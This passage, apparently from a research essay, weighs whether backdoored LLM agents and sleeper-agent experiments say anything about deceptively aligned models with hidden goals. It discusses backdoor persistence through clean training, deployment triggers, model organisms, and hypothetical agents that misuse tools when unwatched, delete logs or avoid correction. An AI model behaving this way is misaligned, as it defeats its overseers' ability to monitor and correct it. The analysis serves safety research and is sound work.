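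On this view, the studies provide little evidence about goals that a model forms by itself. They start with models that already have the harmful behaviour, so they cannot show how likely it is to arise without an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise notes that the 2024 experiment did not show that deployed models spontaneously become deceptive.

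### Backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals

A more ambitious reading is that the backdoor stands in for a hidden goal. A hypothetical agent with such a goal would misuse its access whenever it was sure nobody was watching, and otherwise do its work properly. If its developer trained it on good trajectories and rewarded finished tasks, the training would cover only situations in which the agent already behaves well, so it would not directly correct what the agent does unobserved. Clean fine-tuning has the same limitation when a backdoor's trigger never appears in the data.

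The agent results support this step of the argument. In Boisvert and colleagues' reinforcement-learning test, the agent became much better at its job, but the leak still occurred almost every time. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that relies on a model's assessment of its own conduct. The method failed to detect or correct a sleeper agent, a chat model built on Llama 3 8B, while the bad behaviour was dormant, but corrected the behaviour once the researchers had activated it. The paper reports this result briefly and for only one model, but it compares dormant and active behaviour directly, which the agent studies rarely do.

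The analogy between backdoored agents and deceptively aligned models is weaker beyond this step. In every agent study here, researchers planted the harmful action by training on examples of it, so the agent doesn't need a goal that motivates its behavior. A deceptively aligned model would have to arrive at its harmful actions from a goal, and would behave well in training to serve that same goal.

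The triggers are also mostly fixed patterns that don't indicate whether the agent could misbehave undetected. Even the deployment marker of 2024 may work only as a string of characters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of that sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B. It found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of these made the model produce the hateful text. If the model had been waiting to be deployed, telling it that it was deployed should have triggered that text.

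In BadAgent and in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the agent announces the trigger before it acts, rather than concealing it, because it was trained to. The other backdoored agents don't announce the trigger, but this isn't evidence that they are concealing it, since nobody trained them to announce it. None of these results show an agent planning an attack, weighing the risk of discovery, or behaving well to avoid being changed.

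These differences could affect persistence in either direction. A goal that influences many kinds of behaviour might be harder to remove than a link to one command, or it might be easier, because ordinary training would affect more of what the goal depends on. If the agent results are evidence about hidden goals, a backdoor that survived in Boisvert and colleagues' agents is a reason for pessimism, and one that faded in Zhan and colleagues' agents is a reason for some optimism. The evidence doesn't show which of them a real hidden goal would resemble.

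### Persistence without motives

Supporters of the second reading can reply that they are asking whether training removes behaviour that it never elicits. A planted backdoor is enough to study that, even if the agent has no motives. Similarly, biologists deliberately infect laboratory animals to test a treatment, without claiming that the infection arose naturally.

*Three types of model organism* states this reply more precisely. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers build or train to have a flaw they want to study. The essay distinguishes three types: worst-case organisms, which stress-test a safety method; natural ones, which show how a flaw could emerge in realistic training; and constructed ones, which are meant to resemble the feared system. It places sleeper agents among the worst cases. The hope is that bad behaviour is strictly harder to prevent in such a model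 than in the real system, so a method that works on the model should also work in practice.

The reply succeeds for the narrow question. If a planted behaviour survives clean training, good performance afterwards cannot prove that no hidden behaviour remains, whatever its origin. The hope about worst cases, however, depends on the backdoor being hard to remove. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* found that training models to speak in a different style could suppress most of its backdoors, and that training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others. A safety method that works on such fragile backdoors may succeed mainly because the backdoors are weak.

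Planted behaviour may also be too easy to find. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that researchers usually plant such behaviour by fine-tuning a model after its main training, and that recent work suggests this makes it unrealistically easy to identify from the model's internals. This is a reason to be cautious about the traces of trigger recognition that Huang and colleagues reported inside their treated agent. A goal that formed gradually throughout training might leave different traces, or none that the same tools could detect.

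### Evidence that would support the stronger reading

To support a claim about hidden goals, researchers would need to see the behaviour arise without training on examples of it. For example, an agent trained on realistic tasks with an imperfect reward might misuse its tools only when monitoring seems absent. If the misuse persisted after further training on good behaviour, it would be much more direct evidence about deceptive alignment than any planted backdoor.

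The agent would also have to respond to the meaning of its situation. A test could vary the evidence that nobody is watching, using cues that never appeared with the harmful action in training, and check whether the agent acts on all of them. *SilentCall* credits Price and colleagues (2024) with backdoors triggered by news from after a model's training data ends. These partly meet the requirement because no single headline is the trigger, but those researchers planted the behaviour too.

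Showing that an agent conceals harmful actions requires separate evidence. An agent that had never seen examples of concealment would provide strong evidence if it deleted the log of a harmful action or delayed the action until a check had finished. Failing to mention the action would be much weaker evidence.

The hardest part is showing that a motive causes the persistence. Researchers could compare agents that perform the same harmful action equally reliably, only some of which also reason about avoiding correction, and give them all the same clean training. If the reasoning mattered, changing what an agent believes about its training should change how long the behaviour lasts. The 2024 comparison of models with and without hidden reasoning was an early attempt at such a test, but the replication got the opposite result, so a single new experiment would not settle the question. *Three types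 of model organism* suggests building several models of the same feared system independently and looking for behaviour they share. Shared behaviour would be less likely to come from one team's choice of optimiser or training data.
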